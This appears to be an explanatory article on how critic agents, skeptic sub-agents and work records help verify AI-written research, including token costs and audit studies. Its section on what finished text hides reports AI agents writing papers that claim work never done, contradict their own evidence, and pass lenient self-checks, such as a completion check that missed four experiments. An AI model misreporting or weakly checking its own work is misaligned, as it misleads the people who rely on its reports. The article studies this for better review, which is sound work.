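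Over five runs, the critic made 119 points, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. In every run, the critic changed how the agent measured or compared things. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent had planned to test its method against a classifier-made map, but switched to farmers' declarations because the map's errors would have affected both the method and the test.

The critic never changed which question the agent chose. The agent's instructions forbid it to accept or reject a question based on the critic's rankings, so this is weaker evidence that the agent resists criticism than it would otherwise be.

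The agent adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings fully and the other 11 partly. The most serious finding concerned a study of whether numerical summaries of satellite images (embeddings) help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. The draft reported an improvement, but shuffled data had produced changes just as large. The agent instead wrote that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established". This also narrowed the claim, which was the right response here because the evidence did not support the original.

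Fujimura's agent may have responded better because it could still change the design easily when it received the critic's points. But it also used a newer model and chose its own questions, partly for feasibility, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of timing. Fujimura did not compare papers made with and without the critic. Two other models reviewed the final papers, but they did not see the records or the first reviewer's findings. The agent may therefore have recorded a finding as adopted without adequately fixing the problem.

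### What the checking costs

Anthropic reported in 2025 that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many as a chat. These figures cover all the work, including searching and writing. Anthropic concluded that using several agents makes economic sense only if the task is valuable enough to pay for the better result.

Balic counted the agents in the /deep-research run on whether LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. The run took about 13 minutes and used 2.36 million tokens and 98 agents:

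| Task | Agents |
|---|---|
| Splitting the question into search queries | 1 |
| Searching | 5 |
| Reading pages and extracting claims | 16 |
| Trying to refute claims | 75 |
| Writing the report | 1 |

Balic did not record the split between input and output tokens. At list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the run would have cost between $12 and $59, ignoring discounts for reused text. The true cost was probably nearer the lower end, because more than three quarters of the agents were skeptics, which read much more than they write.

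The 75 skeptics checked only 25 of the run's 77 claims and refuted four of them. The limit on the number of claims excluded the other 52. Some of those were probably duplicates, since the 21 confirmed claims came down to seven findings, but others may have been sound and useful. A claim's absence from such a report is therefore poor evidence that it is false.

The script puts the most important claims from the best sources first, so the remaining claims probably include more weak ones. Of the first 25 claims, 21 (84%) were sound, but that rate can't be assumed for the rest. The remaining claims may also include a qualification that an agent rated as unimportant. Without it, the report could be too confident even if every finding were well supported. SkillsMP's version ends each report with the numbers of claims that the skeptics checked, confirmed and refuted. Adding the number of claims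 extracted would show readers how many the skeptics never examined.

Checking all 77 claims in the same way would take 231 skeptics and 254 agents in total. At the average token use per agent in Balic's run, that would be about 6.1 million tokens. Giving each claim one skeptic instead would take 77 skeptics, only two more than in the actual run. Each verdict would be less reliable, but Kohli's results suggest that three votes are worth fewer than two independent ones, so the loss might be acceptable when coverage matters more than certainty.

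Using more agents helps mainly on hard questions. Balic cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 on BrowseComp, where teams of agents got the company's highest score, 93.3%. On questions that most models could already answer, a team typically worked at 0.8 times the speed of a single agent.

Checking takes a much smaller share of the time when the research itself is slow. Fujimura's critic cost about $2 per run, and the reviewer took 20 to 73 minutes to check drafts that had taken 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work.

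### What the finished text does not show

Someone who reads only the finished report can miss defects that are obvious from the agent's records. In *Into the Unknown*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists who had worked on the original papers chose the directions and set the standards. Each agent had to submit its code and logs with its paper, and a judge running on GPT-6 Astra compared them.

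Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, and none met all of the scientists' conditions. These were the most common defects, and many papers had more than one:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not do | 68 |

A careful reader of the paper could hardly detect any of these, because an experiment that never took place can still be described consistently. The agents often missed them too, despite having the records. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that every planned experiment had finished. The program took its list from the code that launched the experiments, which had left out four of them, and reported that all 41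 were complete. A critic that checks only the claims the writer lists can make a similar mistake. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement and documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution, much like the agents in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues.

The figure of 114 depends on a strict rule under which a paper failed for a single violation. If papers had needed to meet only 90% of the integrity criteria, 104 would still have failed. GPT-6 Astra also judged its own papers, which did best, with 11 of 15 passing. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many but ranked the groups of agents in the same order. The exact failure rate is therefore uncertain.

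Direct comparisons also show that records of the work help reviewers. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), Luo and others found that auditors who saw only the manuscripts of AI-written papers judged 53.7% of cases correctly, little better than guessing on a balanced set. With the records, accuracy was 81.5%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar result from ResearchArena. The best agent's papers matched the average human conference submission when reviewers saw only the papers, but not when they could also see the underlying files. Under the review standard in *FARS* (2026), a system that has generated 166 papers, reviewers should compare each paper with its code, logs and raw data.

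Reports based on web research involve fewer experiments that could be left out, but they also contain claims about the agent's own work. For example, a statement that no later ruling exists depends on what the agent searched for, which a reader can check only in the agent's log.

### What a reader needs to check a claim again

A reader needs the passage, the address and a record of the check to recheck a claim without repeating the research. For the CMA's closure date, the passage is the line of the timetable that contains it. When the passage is next to the claim, the reader can judge in seconds whether it supports the claim. The address lets the reader go to the source and look for context that the passage leaves out. Pages change, so the date of retrieval is useful too.

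The record of a check should show who or what made it, what material the checker had, and what the checker concluded. Without a record, a claim that survived three skeptics looks the same as one that nobody examined, and a failed check can look like a successful one. The record should also include the version of the sentence that the critic saw, since /deep-research merges claims after the vote.

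Claude Code keeps much of this information. The person who ran /deep-research can open each skeptic and read its instructions, recent tool calls and result. Someone who receives only the report can't see these records unless the sender includes them or a summary of them.

Recording every change in the evidence behind a paper also has drawbacks. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a system that does this, notes that the system has to store outdated versions and gives reviewers more to read. Complete records also do not settle every dispute. Fujimura's reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts from their records, and its most important objections were to how the agent had interpreted those numbers.
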